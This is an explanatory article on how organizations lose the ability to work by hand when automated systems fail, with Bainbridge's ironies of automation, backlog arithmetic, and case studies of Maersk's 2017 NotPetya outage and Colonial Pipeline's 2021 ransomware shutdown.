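# Loss of manual fallback when automated systems fail

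## What a manual fallback is and how it is lost

Ports, pipelines, airlines and hospitals now run much of their daily work through software. An attack, a bad update or an ordinary fault can stop that software. A manual fallback is a way for people to do the work, wholly or partly, without the automated system that normally does it. A shop assistant who writes receipts by hand while the till is dead is using one, and so is a technician who drives to a pumping station and turns the valve by hand. Fallback capacity is the share of normal output that people can deliver this way and how long they can keep it up.

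An organization can easily be unaware of how well it could work manually until an outage forces it to try. Among the best-documented outages are those at the shipping company Maersk in 2017 and the US fuel carrier Colonial Pipeline in 2021, and the worldwide failure that a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike caused in 2024. The loss of manual fallback has also entered the debate on AI safety. An organization that hands work to an AI system, and then loses the people who could do that work themselves, may find it hard to stop using the system when it fails, even if the system has no goals of its own and doesn't resist.

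### Running slowly, stopping and repairing

Degraded operation means running at reduced volume, speed or quality while a system is down. In its 2023 guide to the security of industrial control systems, the US standards agency NIST recommends that engineers design for it in stages, from normal operation with full automation, to an emergency mode with less automation and busier operators, to manual operation with no automation. Many fallbacks are only partly manual, such as when an office loses its order system and carries on with a spreadsheet.

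A safe stop means halting an operation without harm when nobody can run it safely. For example, a factory might shut down its production line in the proper order, with nobody hurt and nothing broken. Output falls to zero, but stopping may well be the right choice, and a company that stops on purpose may still be able to continue operating. The US federal rule on contingency plans, as reproduced by ATO Pathways, lists system shutdown and fallback to a manual mode as separate actions.

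Manual repair means restoring failed machines or software by hand. Unlike a manual fallback, it serves no customers until it is finished, though people confuse the two because both involve tired staff working through the night. Technicians who reinstall five hundred laptops one at a time are doing manual repair, while the receptionist taking bookings on a notepad is the fallback. NIST's *Contingency Planning Guide for Federal Information Systems* (2010) lists restoring systems on other equipment and doing the affected work manually as separate approaches, with the warning that manual work is typically acceptable only for short disruptions. Richard Horne, who heads Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, made the same distinction in 2025 when he wrote, in a foreword reported by The Independent, that every organization should have a plan for operating without its IT and for rebuilding that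 IT quickly.

### What a fallback needs

A working fallback has six requirements, and everyday life supplies an example of each one going missing.

- Skilled people. A driver who has followed satellite navigation for ten years loses the signal and cannot find her way across a town she crosses every week.
- Enough of them. A supermarket with twenty self-checkout machines and two cashiers loses the machines on a Saturday. Both cashiers are excellent, and the queue still goes out of the door.
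- Information that survives the outage. A man's phone goes flat, he borrows another, and he finds that he knows nobody's number.
- Equipment that people can work by hand. An electric garage door with no release cord keeps the car inside during a power cut.
- Written procedures, which hospitals and others call downtime procedures. A restaurant's card reader fails and there are paper slips in a drawer, but nobody on shift knows how large a sum they may accept or where the slips go afterwards.
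- Practice. A household owns a fire extinguisher with clear instructions on the side, and the first time anyone reads them is during the fire.

A manual fallback needs several things, and having more of one rarely makes up for lacking another. For example, ten experienced clerks cannot ship an order if none of them can see what the customer ordered.

Some fallbacks are lost only during the outage, because the fault that stops the system stops them too. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. One example is a recovery plan stored only on the network that failed. After cyberattacks on Marks & Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover, the British authorities urged firms to keep their plans on paper or otherwise offline, as Digital Watch reported in *UK government urges firms to keep paper backups for cyberattack recovery*. Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984, reissued 1999), a sociologist's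 study of disasters in high-risk technology, opens with an everyday example. Someone on the way to a job interview has locked the keys indoors and lent out the spare. The neighbor's car has a broken generator. Buses and taxis had seemed to be separate backups, but a bus drivers' strike removes both, because it also leaves every taxi taken.

### Bainbridge's ironies

People can lose skill and practice without anyone deciding to give them up. The classic account of how this happens is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a five-page paper by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. The paper is about process industries, with some examples from the cockpit.

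Her argument begins with a designer who thinks operators are unreliable. He automates whatever he can and leaves people the tasks he could not work out how to automate, whether or not they are good at them. In a mostly automated plant, those tasks are mainly watching the equipment and taking over when it malfunctions.

An operator who takes over from an automated system needs manual skill. Experienced operators can move a process to a new setting with few adjustments, and the output changes smoothly. Beginners overshoot, and the output swings back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching a screen may control the process like a beginner when a fault occurs. They will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from the fault or from their own clumsy correction.

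Knowledge also depends on regular use. People retrieve quickly what they use often, and they come to understand a plant by acting on it and seeing the results, which they cannot do in a classroom. The operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for the process, but an operator who has just answered an alarm has not had that time.

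Operators usually have to take over when something has already gone wrong and the plant needs unusual actions. They should then be more skilled and less busy than average. But automation leaves them only the rare, hard cases, so they lose the skill they would have kept up by handling routine ones.

Careful monitoring does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not effectively monitor a display for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Alarms can replace constant watching, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. A control system can also hide a problem by compensating for it, so operators see the drift only once it is out of control.

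Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later recruits would have no way to acquire. If so, the loss takes years to show. A fallback can look sound in one outage and be gone by the next, even if the procedures haven't changed, because the people who remembered how to do the work have retired.

Her remedies are fairly modest. Operators could run the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, where managers would dismiss that idea, practice on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she wants training to teach general strategies more than fixed responses. Where shutting down is simple and inexpensive, she wants the system to shut itself down. An aircraft cannot do that in flight, so a pilot or an autopilot must stabilize it. She does not expect people to help with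 failures that unfold within seconds, so she says engineers must provide a reliable automatic response. If they cannot, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says they should not build the plant. Her "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

This reasoning draws on small studies and plant experience, and it gives no estimate of how fast skill decays or how much output a rusty operator can still deliver. Casner and colleagues found in 2014 that airline pilots who rely on cockpit automation keep their manual control better than the cognitive skills that hand flying requires, a result cited in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026). Manual control may therefore last longer than Bainbridge feared, and judgment may decline first. Her central point has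 held up well enough that Strauch's *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a review of her paper's influence, is subtitled "Still Unresolved After All These Years". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends the point to AI agents, and researchers have begun to test it in experiments on AI and unaided skill.

The argument fits control rooms and cockpits best. Tasks such as writing out a baggage tag do not take years to learn, so an airline or warehouse that cannot work by hand is more likely to lack people or information than expertise.

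### Staff who are no longer there

Firms also lose the staff needed for a manual fallback, since they often automate to save wages. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model of whether to keep workers engaged. When the AI system outperforms the worker, keeping the worker engaged reduces output now but builds skill that the firm will need when the AI fails. A manager whose bonus depends on results during normal operation has little reason to accept the lower output.

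Switching off an automated system does not restore the capacity to do its work manually. *AI Debris* (2026), a paper on what failed AI systems leave behind, warns that an organization may then face a shortage of skilled staff, lost tacit knowledge and weak confidence in human decisions. The argument is conceptual, draws on earlier research and does not quantify the loss. The law offers limited help so far. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out, the Act does not specify how those people stay competent while AI does the routine work. Nor does it specify how to verify that they would be competent when the automated part is unavailable.

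### How long the work can wait

Whether people can improvise a fallback after a failure or must prepare it beforehand depends largely on what Perrow calls tight coupling. *When Accidents Are Normal* quotes his definition of the term, which he took from mechanics, as "no slack or buffer or give between two items". The parts of a tightly coupled system affect one another quickly, leaving little time to intervene. Work cannot wait, the steps come in a fixed order, and only one method reaches the goal. Perrow's encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* gives a dam as an example, because nobody can isolate a failed part. A university is loosely coupled, because another teacher can fill in for an absent one and students can take courses in a different order. In *Normal Accidents*, the US research agency AHRQ judges that only hospitals are tightly coupled within health care.

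People in a loosely coupled operation can often invent a substitute on the spot. In a tightly coupled one, Perrow argues, designers have to plan substitutes in advance, though he allows for some improvisation. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators circulated coolant with two pumps that were not designed for cooling the core. One failed rather quickly, and the other ran for days. Organizations can also add slack on purpose. In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its foreign counterparts advised operators to build isolation points into industrial systems to contain an attack and keep essential services going, as Plumb (2026) reported in *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks*.

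### The arithmetic of a backlog

Work that can wait during an outage builds up into a backlog, which staff must clear after systems return. In a hypothetical 5-day outage, customers bring 100 jobs a day. The backlog reaches 200 jobs if staff can do 60 a day by hand, and 400 if they can do only 20. If the restored system handles 110 jobs a day and new jobs still arrive at 100 a day, staff can clear only 10 old jobs a day. Clearing the backlog then takes 20 days in the first case and 40 in the second.

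In general, let D be daily demand, M the number of jobs people can do by hand each day, T the length of the outage in days, and R the daily capacity of the restored system. As long as M is no greater than D, and R is greater than D:

Backlog = (D − M) × T

Days to clear it = (D − M) × T ÷ (R − D)

| Manual capacity (jobs a day) | Backlog after 5 days | Days to clear at 110 a day | Days to clear at 150 a day |
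|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 200 | 20 | 4 |
| 20 | 400 | 40 | 8 |
| 0 | 500 | 50 | 10 |

The spare capacity of the restored system, R − D, matters as much as anything people do during the outage. A business that normally runs close to its limit recovers slowly from even a short failure, and one with no spare capacity never catches up.

As manual capacity falls, customers' total waiting grows faster than the peak backlog. The backlog rises steadily to its peak and then falls steadily to zero, so the total waiting is half the peak multiplied by the whole period, including the outage. With a manual capacity of 60, that is 200 × 25 ÷ 2, or 2,500 job-days. With a capacity of 20, it is 400 × 45 ÷ 2, or 9,000 job-days, which is 3.6 times as much waiting for twice the peak backlog.

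Manual capacity is also likely to fall as staff tire. If they manage 60 jobs a day for two days and then 20 a day for three, the backlog is 320 and takes 32 days to clear.

The formula leaves out several things that affect the backlog and how long it takes to clear. Some work can't be done later, such as selling a seat on a plane that has already left, so it never joins the backlog. Customers who go elsewhere also shorten the queue, so a small backlog after a long outage can be a bad sign. Errors made by hand add work, because somebody has to find them and redo the jobs. Staff also often have to type their paper records into the restored system, which uses some of the spare capacity. In the invented example, that capacity is only 10 jobs a day, so typing that takes as much effort as 5 jobs a day would double the recovery time.

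## Maersk in 2017: ten days without IT systems

On Tuesday 27 June 2017, malicious software disabled most of the office computers at A.P. Moller-Maersk, a Danish shipping group. *Cyberattack* (Wesley, Dau and Roth, 2019), a business-school teaching case based on published sources, puts the group's share of world container shipping at about 18%. Staff switched to paper, private phones and spreadsheets, and the chairman later said they had handled 80% of the usual volume by hand. That would be a very high fallback capacity for a company of this size, but Maersk's own figures from 2017 support only part of the claim.

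### How the malware got in

The malware, which researchers named NotPetya, displayed a ransom demand, but the attackers had provided no way to recover the files, so it effectively destroyed them. It reached Maersk through MeDoc, a Ukrainian program for filing tax returns. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), the attackers hid it in a MeDoc update, which a server in Maersk's Ukrainian office downloaded on 22 June. The malware had no visible effect for the next five days.

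In Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk's tech chief*, Adam Banks, then Maersk's head of technology, said that on 26 June an administrator with rights across the network logged on to that server, took an inventory and logged off. This left login details on the machine for NotPetya to harvest. The next day the malware spread through the company's network in seven minutes and encrypted the infected machines within about an hour.

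Banks said that Maersk had installed the relevant Windows patch, which blocked only one of the ways NotPetya could spread. Wesley and colleagues report that senior system administrators warned in 2016 about old software that no longer received security patches, and that management approved an upgrade. The administrators never carried it out, because their bonuses depended on keeping the existing systems running.

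Part of the outage was deliberate. Maersk's *Interim Report for Q2 2017* (2017) explains that the company closed infected networks and shut down other systems as a precaution, because its container businesses exchange data with partners worldwide. Three businesses lost their systems: Maersk Line, which runs the container ships; APM Terminals, which runs the ports; and Damco, a freight forwarder.

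### What kept working and what stopped

Maersk's ships kept sailing, and the company reported full control of all of them throughout. According to Wesley and colleagues, this was because most ships had no connection to the network at the time and crews must have procedures for working independently in an emergency. Idaho National Laboratory describes more trouble at sea, including infected computers that crews used to communicate with ports. Maersk also reported normal operations at six of its nine businesses, including Maersk Tankers. But a manager there recalled that the attack hit his division too and that his staff carried on with pen and paper, so the operations Maersk reported as normal may have included some improvised work.

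Online booking, which normally brought in about 90% of orders, stopped at once and stayed down for two days. Idaho National Laboratory counted 17 terminals with crane and gate problems, out of the 76 that Maersk listed that quarter. Pier 400, Maersk's terminal in Los Angeles and the largest in that port, closed from 27 June to 1 July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017). At Port Elizabeth in New Jersey, where 3,000 trucks arrive on an ordinary day, more than 800 stood in a line over a mile long. Some drivers waited six hours before police told them to turn around. One driver learned of the attack through an email from a Gmail account, which gave no reopening time for the port.

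Maersk's chief executive, Søren Skou, told investors in August that affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days. In November, he said the stoppage had lasted three to five days at a number of them, according to Maersk's *Q3 2017 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2017). The later estimate fits the dates at Pier 400 better.

Closed containers look much alike. A crane driver can lift one without knowing what is inside, but somebody has to tell him which one to lift and which truck or ship it goes on, and Maersk's staff had lost the records they needed to do that. The Daily Swig's *Serendipity intervened to rescue world’s largest shipping conglomerate in 2017* reports that Andy Powell, the company's security chief, said nobody knew what was in the containers. People on the ground had to check by hand, and they worried most about medicines that would spoil. Wesley and colleagues attribute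 the closure in Los Angeles to the shutdown of the network as a whole. It is hard to separate the effect of losing the cargo records from that of losing the gates and cranes, and at many terminals they probably all failed together.

### Paper, WhatsApp and sticky notes

Fortune (2017) reported the day after the attack that office staff were taking orders manually and through whatever channels still worked. They had particular difficulty with orders placed just before the breakdown, because those existed only in systems nobody could open. The company told the Los Angeles Times that workers were improvising with Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes. Customers who stayed with Maersk often stuck notes on their packages and tracked them in Excel.

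Even reaching colleagues was difficult. The desk phones ran over the same network as the computers and went down with them. The emergency team needed people's private numbers and email addresses, and many of these were stored in the personnel database, which was also down. Banks sent his assistant to write out phone numbers on a sheet of A4 paper.

Maersk needed help from port authorities with customs. Goods normally need clearance before they leave a port, and the company could not file the documents. According to Banks, port authorities let its cargo through for four weeks without clearance, on the understanding that Maersk would file everything afterwards. He credited this arrangement and the company's openness about the attack with getting 95% of containers to their destinations on time. That figure is hard to reconcile with what Maersk told investors in November, when Soren Toft, chief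 operating officer of Maersk Line, said that the attack had significantly hampered operations in the third quarter and that the company was still working to restore the reliability of its network.

### Testing the 20% figure

Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2018 that the company had no IT for ten days (quoted in iTnews, *Maersk had to reinstall all IT systems after NotPetya infection*). In that time, he said, it installed 4,000 servers, 45,000 PCs and 2,500 applications, which he would have expected to take six months. He said volume fell by only 20%, "so we managed 80 percent of that volume manually".

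Skou had given analysts weekly figures five months earlier, recorded in Maersk's *Q2 2017 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2017). The figures are in forty-foot equivalents, each equal to one forty-foot container or two twenty-foot ones. He gave only week numbers, so the dates below are calculated from the calendar.

| Week in 2017 | Maersk Line volume (forty-foot equivalents) | Against normal |
|---|---|---|
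| Before the attack | 210,000 | |
| 26 June to 2 July (attack on the Tuesday) | 212,000 | +1% |
| 3 to 9 July | 160,000 | −24% |
| 10 to 16 July | 180,000 | −14% |
| 17 to 23 July | 200,000 | −5% |

Over the two weeks from 3 to 16 July, volume averaged 170,000 a week, or 19% below normal. Snabe's 20% probably comes from this drop, and it is a good measure of lost volume. Skou put the total loss at about 70,000 forty-foot equivalents. In Maersk's *Interim Report Q3 2017* (2017), he attributed a 2.5% fall in Maersk Line's quarterly volume to the recovery effort, which is about 68,000 of the roughly 2.7 million units the line was carrying each quarter.

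The word "manually" is misleading. The fewest systems were working in the days right after the attack, but volume that week was slightly above normal. Skou explained that a great deal of cargo was already in the system. Volume dropped the following week because customers had been unable to make bookings in late June. By then the systems were coming back. Maersk was accepting bookings from existing customers on 29 June, and Smith (2017) reported that it reopened its key applications on 3 July, the first day of the worst week. Over the two weeks that contain Snabe's ten days, 26 June to 9 July, volume was down only 11%. The 20% figure therefore describes a fortnight in which staff used both paper and returning software. Nobody has published a figure for how much they moved on paper alone.

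The figure also doesn't establish a fallback capacity of 80%, because some customers moved their cargo elsewhere. Fox Business' *Maersk Posts Surprise Loss, Warns of Cyberattack Impact* reported that the missing 70,000 containers went to other shipping lines. Some customers with tight schedules paid for air freight, and Maersk offered to compensate them, at a cost that Wesley and colleagues put at millions of dollars per customer. In the backlog arithmetic, these jobs left the queue. If these customers had stayed, staff might have carried more than 80%, or the backlog might only have grown longer, and we can't tell which from the figure.

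The figure is also an average over a whole shipping line, so it combines Pier 400, which moved nothing for about four days, with ships at sea that carried on as usual. A container that arrives two weeks late still counts in full. The figure also covers a short period in which customs officials waived their rules and customers helped, so it doesn't show what the same people could have delivered in a sixth week.

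The loss of nearly all its office computers reduced Maersk Line's volume by about a fifth for two weeks. That is a much smaller drop than you would expect from the chairman's description of a company with "no IT", and the manual work must have been a large part of the reason.

### What it cost, and how long the repair took

In August 2017 Maersk estimated the damage at $200 million to $300 million, mostly from revenue lost in July. In November it narrowed the range to $250 million to $300 million, and its finance chief, Jakob Stausholm, put the figure at the high end. Maersk Line's average rate in the second quarter was $2,086 per forty-foot equivalent unit, so 70,000 units would have brought in about $146 million, roughly half of the total. Extra operating costs and rebuilding the IT systems account for much of the rest.

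Some of the extra cost came from keeping volume up, so a fallback can look efficient if one counts only the containers moved. Maersk Line deployed 10.7% more ship capacity in the third quarter than a year earlier. Skou attributed a quarter of that increase, equivalent to adding almost 3% to the fleet, to cleaning up after the attack. The company also waived storage charges for the first two weeks of July.

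Later estimates are higher. In 2019, Banks put the cost at $350 million. In a 2025 talk, after he had left the company, he put it at $700 million before any lost revenue, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. The amounts Maersk reported to investors at the time seem the better evidence, since the company had to stand behind them in its accounts.

Snabe's ten days also conflict with other accounts of the repair, unless he meant the time it took to get a working core running. According to Banks's timeline in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, technicians restored the user directory between the fourth and ninth days, all global applications within two weeks and all laptops within four weeks. Deloitte, which helped with the work, reports in *Delivering sustainable transformation in the wake of A.P. Moller Maersk’s global cyber* that rebuilding the entire technology estate took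 five weeks. Banks said in 2025 that three months passed before the business was fully back online.

These dates can all be roughly right, because people mean different things by "restored". Even the reported number of applications varies, from Banks's 1,200 to Snabe's 2,500, and Maersk gave 1,500 in the week after the attack. The customers' view is probably the most useful. On 25 July, four weeks after the attack, Maersk told customers that online quotes were available again and that it was clearing the last of the backlog. It warned of continuing problems in some places "due to manual processing and capacity restrictions".

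### The copy that survived a power cut

The weak point in Maersk's repair was its domain controllers. Large Windows networks depend on these servers to store records of users and what each may open, in a directory Microsoft calls Active Directory. Technicians can reinstall a laptop without the directory, but the laptop's user cannot log on to the company's shared systems.

Maersk had about 150 domain controllers, and each could serve as a backup for the others. This protected against a fire or a failed disk in one office, but not against malware that reached nearly all of them within minutes, a clear example of a common-cause failure. Wesley and colleagues report that the company backed up its other data offline every few days but had no offline backups of the controllers.

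Andy Greenberg described what happened next in a 2018 Wired article, which Bekker (2018), in *Inside a Domain Controller Nightmare*, recommended to Windows administrators. As Wesley and colleagues retell it, the recovery team in London called one site after another and found every domain controller destroyed, until they heard from the office in Ghana. A power cut had taken its controller offline before the attack, leaving the data intact. The local connection was so slow that sending the data would have taken days, and going online risked infecting the last good copy. Nobody in the Ghana office had a visa for Britain, so an employee carried the hard drive to Nigeria and handed it to a colleague, who flew with it to London.

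Greenberg's account is journalism based on interviews, not a forensic report. He told the podcast Darknet Diaries that he spent about nine months on NotPetya, looking for anyone willing to talk. Two Maersk executives, Powell and Banks, have since told the story differently. Both place the surviving copy in Lagos, Nigeria, but Powell said the server flew first class with a human escort, while Banks said the drive travelled on the corporate jet. A handover in Nigeria might explain the confusion, but the location remains unsettled. In every version, one copy survived because of a power cut, which is what matters most for a study of fallbacks.

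Banks estimated that the drive shortened the recovery by as much as four weeks. As a rough illustration, if Maersk Line had spent those four weeks at the volume of its worst week, 50,000 forty-foot equivalents below normal, it would have lost another 200,000, almost three times what it did lose. The additional loss might have been even larger, because key applications were already open again during the worst week.

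The rest of the repair also went less smoothly than the ten-day version suggests. Backups of the mainframes and Linux servers had survived, but the index of those backups was on an infected machine. Technicians planned to send each office a clean version of Windows on USB sticks, but found that no store had enough of them. They bought many of the first 2,000 replacement laptops from high-street shops. Sales and support staff learned to set up PCs so that the specialists could do other work, which presumably left fewer people to answer customers. Many people from outside the company helped, but it is unclear how many. Deloitte counts more than 130 of its own people, and Banks remembered 10,000 from Deloitte and IBM together.

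### Records and repair, more than skill

Skilled people are one of the things a manual fallback needs, and Maersk seems to have had them. Within hours, clerks were writing down orders and crews were sailing ships, apparently without retraining. Wesley and colleagues note that much shipping paperwork was still on paper in 2017, so many staff were used to handling it. This was not a test of skill, and people may have made errors by hand that nobody counted. Still, the accounts of the outage give no sign that work stopped because people had forgotten how to do it.

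Maersk's staff did not know what was in each container, where it was going, what customers had ordered on the morning of the attack or how to reach their colleagues. They also had no reliable way to repair the systems, and found one by luck.

Banks said that Maersk had no plan for the destruction of all its IT, and that its plans for continuing service and for restoring systems were in a single document. He has since insisted on separate plans, so that whoever writes the plan for continuing service has to assume that no technology is available. He also concluded that a backup is not safe if it stays connected to the network.

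Snabe doubted that people could rescue the company the same way again. He said at Davos that human resilience would no longer be enough once every document was digital and ships sailed themselves. One Maersk terminal may already have been close to that point in 2017. Skou told analysts that the new, fully automated terminal in Rotterdam had significant downtime after the attack. Software there moved the containers as well as tracking them, so a clerk with a complete paper list might still have had no way to get a container off a ship.

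## Colonial Pipeline in 2021: a precautionary shutdown and a partial manual restart

A long-distance pipeline, like Maersk's automated terminal in Rotterdam, needs software to move its cargo. Colonial Pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel through about 5,500 miles of pipe between Texas and New York. Its control-room staff start pumps, open valves and read pressures remotely with SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), the software that connects them to equipment in the field.

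On Friday 7 May 2021, Colonial found ransomware on its office computers and shut down the whole pipeline as a precaution. Investigators found no sign that the attackers had reached SCADA, the pipeline's control system. Colonial began a full restart five days after the shutdown. In the meantime, staff ran some lines by hand and delivered nearly 1 million barrels, roughly 8% of the normal flow.

A federal rule also required Colonial to test a communication plan for manual operation every year, but according to its own documents, it had no specific plan. The regulator later alleged that the lack of a plan had made the outage worse, which Colonial denied.

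### From the ransom note to the restart

Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, answered senators' questions on 8 June 2021, a month after the attack (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). He said the pipeline normally moves about 100 million gallons a day, or about 45% of the fuel used on the East Coast. DarkSide, a criminal group, had probably got in through an old remote-access account that nobody was supposed to be using and that needed only a password. The group copied nearly 100 gigabytes of data in two hours and encrypted the company's IT systems.

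According to the regulatory record, controllers used SCADA to stop all 5,500 miles of pipe, and Colonial then took SCADA offline as a precaution. The later dates below come mainly from Colonial Pipeline's *Media Statement Update*, a series of notices posted during the outage.

| May 2021 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Friday 7 | Colonial finds the ransomware, stops the pipeline and takes SCADA offline |
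| Saturday 8 | Colonial pays a ransom of about $4.4 million |
| Sunday 9 | Some smaller lines between terminals and delivery points are running; all four main lines are still down |
| Monday 10 | Line 4, from North Carolina to Maryland, is running under manual control |
| Tuesday 11 | Deliveries since the shutdown reach about 967,000 barrels |
| Wednesday 12 | The full restart begins at about 5 p.m. |
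| Thursday 13 | The entire system is running and deliveries have begun in every market |
| Monday 17 | Fuel is moving at normal levels |

The outage lasted about five and a half days if measured to the start of the full restart, or ten if measured to the return of normal flow.

### Stopping on a small chance

Blount told senators that if there was a "one percent chance" that the attackers had got into the control system, it was worth shutting the pipeline down. On the first morning nobody at Colonial knew how far the attackers had got, and he said the company probably didn't know for days. By the time of the hearing, Mandiant, the security firm investigating the attack, had found no evidence that the attackers had reached the control system.

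The shutdown looks reasonable given what staff knew at the time. Senator James Lankford asked whether an intruder could have changed the pressure, volume or flow in the pipe, and Blount replied that this concern had weighed heavily in the decision. The control-room supervisor gave the order under a company policy that lets employees stop work when they see a threat. The safe stop succeeded, with no physical damage to the pipeline.

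On 7 May, Colonial shut down the pipeline using its SCADA software, which it soon stopped trusting. If the ransomware had disabled SCADA first, controllers would have had to instruct people in the field by phone or radio to stop the pumps and close the valves. A written plan for manual shutdown covers that case, though Colonial did not need one that day.

Although the shut-down pipeline delivered no fuel, it still needed manual monitoring because staff could no longer see its condition from the control room. Colonial kept the pipe under pressure so that it could restart faster, and sent people to read the gauges in person. It also had to rule out a physical attack. More than 50 people walked and drove about 5,000 miles of the route each day, and the company flew extra patrols. Blount put the total distance driven at over 29,000 miles.

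With a good manual fallback, Colonial would have lost fewer deliveries by shutting down as a precaution. A company that can keep half its fuel moving under manual control can switch off a suspect control system and lose only the other half. Colonial had to weigh a small chance of sabotage against the loss of nearly all its deliveries. It shut down anyway, but another operator facing the same loss might have left the suspect system running.

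### Running parts of the line by hand

On a short line, manual operation can be fairly simple. Workers at one end open valves and start a pump while others at the far end watch the pressure and direct the fuel into a tank. The two crews have to stay in contact, because closing a valve against moving fuel can send a surge of pressure back up the pipe. On a long main line, many pump stations have to work in step, because changing the flow at one changes the pressure at the next. Longer lines therefore need more people and more communication among them. In Perrow's terms, the main lines are more tightly coupled than short ones.

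Staff also need records of who owns the fuel in the pipe and when each product will arrive, because Colonial carries other companies' fuel and sends different products through the same pipe one after another. Without those records, a pump crew can still move the fuel, just as Maersk's crane drivers could still move cargo, but nobody knows which tank it should go into.

Colonial first restarted its smaller lines, called laterals. By the evening of 10 May it was also running Line 4 by hand, though only "for a limited period of time while existing inventory is available". The fuel came from storage tanks along the route, because the main lines that refill them were still down. By 11 May more laterals were operating manually, and Colonial listed deliveries to markets as far apart as Atlanta, Baltimore and Linden, New Jersey.

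Colonial worked with the Department of Energy to decide which markets to supply first. It gave priority to those that were running short or had no other fuel delivery system, so each barrel probably did more good than it would have on an ordinary day.

### How much is 8%?

The usual estimate divides the fuel moved by hand by five days of normal flow. Colonial reported 967,000 barrels delivered by 5:15 p.m. on 11 May. At a normal flow of about 2.5 million barrels a day, the pipeline would have carried 12.5 million barrels in five days:

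967,000 ÷ (2,500,000 × 5) = 7.7%

Rounding the deliveries up to 1 million gives 8%. Using Blount's figure for normal flow, 100 million gallons a day (about 2.4 million barrels at 42 gallons to the barrel), gives 8.1%. The result depends much more on the period than on the figure for normal flow.

| Period up to the evening of 11 May | Normal flow (barrels) | Share delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Five days, the usual estimate | 12.5 million | 8% |
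| From the shutdown, about 4.5 days | 11.3 million | 9% |
| From the start of 9 May, about 2.7 days | 6.8 million | 14% |
| From the first report of working laterals, 2 days | 5 million | 19% |

The 8% figure is the share of the lost supply that staff replaced. A range of 14% to 19% better describes their pace once they were working, assuming they delivered nothing before 9 May. The company said on 8 May that all pipeline operations had halted, which supports that assumption.

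The count also ends a day before the full restart, which began at about 5 p.m. on 12 May. If manual deliveries continued at the same pace until the restart, the total would be 1.3 to 1.5 million barrels, or about 10% to 11% of normal flow over five and a half days, but deliveries may well have slowed as the tanks emptied.

Staff may not have moved all 967,000 barrels by hand. Colonial's statement gives a total for deliveries "working with our shippers" and mentions manual operation separately. Trottenberg (2021), the deputy secretary of the US Department of Transportation, made a stronger claim in *Pipeline Cybersecurity*, telling a Senate committee that the pipeline had moved nearly a million barrels "on a manual basis" within days. S&P Global (2021) also reported the 967,000 figure but attributed it to the company. The count therefore depends on Colonial's own records, and some of the fuel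 may have moved through local equipment that was still working normally.

A bigger problem is that a barrel counts once whether it travels 20 miles from a storage tank or 1,000 miles from a refinery, and most of the manually operated lines were short. If, hypothetically, the average barrel moved manually went a fifth as far as a normal one, staff would have done less than 2% of the pipeline's usual transport work.

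Fallback capacity also includes how long crews can keep working manually, and here the limit was fuel. Colonial took another 2 million barrels from refineries during the outage but held them for the restart. Without a main line to carry fuel north, even skilled crews would have run out of fuel to deliver. Colonial delivered the 8% from a limited stock while putting most of its effort into repair, so the figure doesn't measure the most a well-prepared company could have moved.

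### The shortage

Assuming the pipeline would have carried about 12.5 million barrels in five days, around 11.5 million did not move. Drivers did not feel the whole loss at once because terminals and filling stations hold stocks, but people drew them down quickly. Senator Rob Portman said that drivers had bought fuel in a panic because they did not know how long the shortage would last. According to Senator Josh Hawley, nearly 16,000 filling stations ran out. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in line at the pump.

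Trucks could relieve local shortages but not replace the pipeline. The federal government let fuel drivers work longer hours, and several governors lifted weight limits on tankers. Even so, a road tanker holds roughly 8,500 gallons, so replacing 100 million gallons a day would have taken nearly 12,000 loads a day, over longer distances than usual.

The shortage continued after the restart. Fuel typically moves through the pipe at 3 to 5 miles an hour, or 72 to 120 miles a day (S&P Global, 2021). The pipe was still full, so deliveries could begin along the route as soon as the pumps started, but new fuel from a refinery 1,000 miles away would take 8 to 14 days to arrive. Several southern areas were still short of fuel on 18 May, the day after Colonial reported normal flow.

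Recovery time also depends on spare capacity. If Colonial could have carried 10% more than normal after the restart, it would have needed 46 days to make up 11.5 million barrels. Some of that demand had disappeared, because commuters who stayed at home for three days did not later burn the fuel they had saved. But panic buying increased demand, leaving some drivers with more fuel than they needed and filling stations with none.

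### Why Colonial chose repair

Hawley asked Blount whether Colonial could operate the pipeline manually if another attack disabled its IT. Blount said that staff had run "small portions" by hand and that managers had discussed doing the same across the whole system. The operations team concluded that repairing the critical IT systems would be quicker.

A simple calculation shows what that judgment depended on. Suppose repair takes P days, organizing manual operation takes H days, and crews can then move m barrels a day. As long as H is less than P, the fuel gained by working manually is:

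m × (P − H)

Suppose repair takes 5.5 days and crews could move 750,000 barrels a day by hand, or 30% of normal. The 30% is invented, since nobody has published an estimate for the whole pipeline. If the company needs five days to find people, station them and set up communications, it can move only 375,000 barrels by hand before the repair is finished, which is hardly worth the risk and distraction. If it has rehearsed and needs one day, it can move about 3.4 million barrels, or about a quarter of what the pipeline would normally have carried in those 5.5 days.

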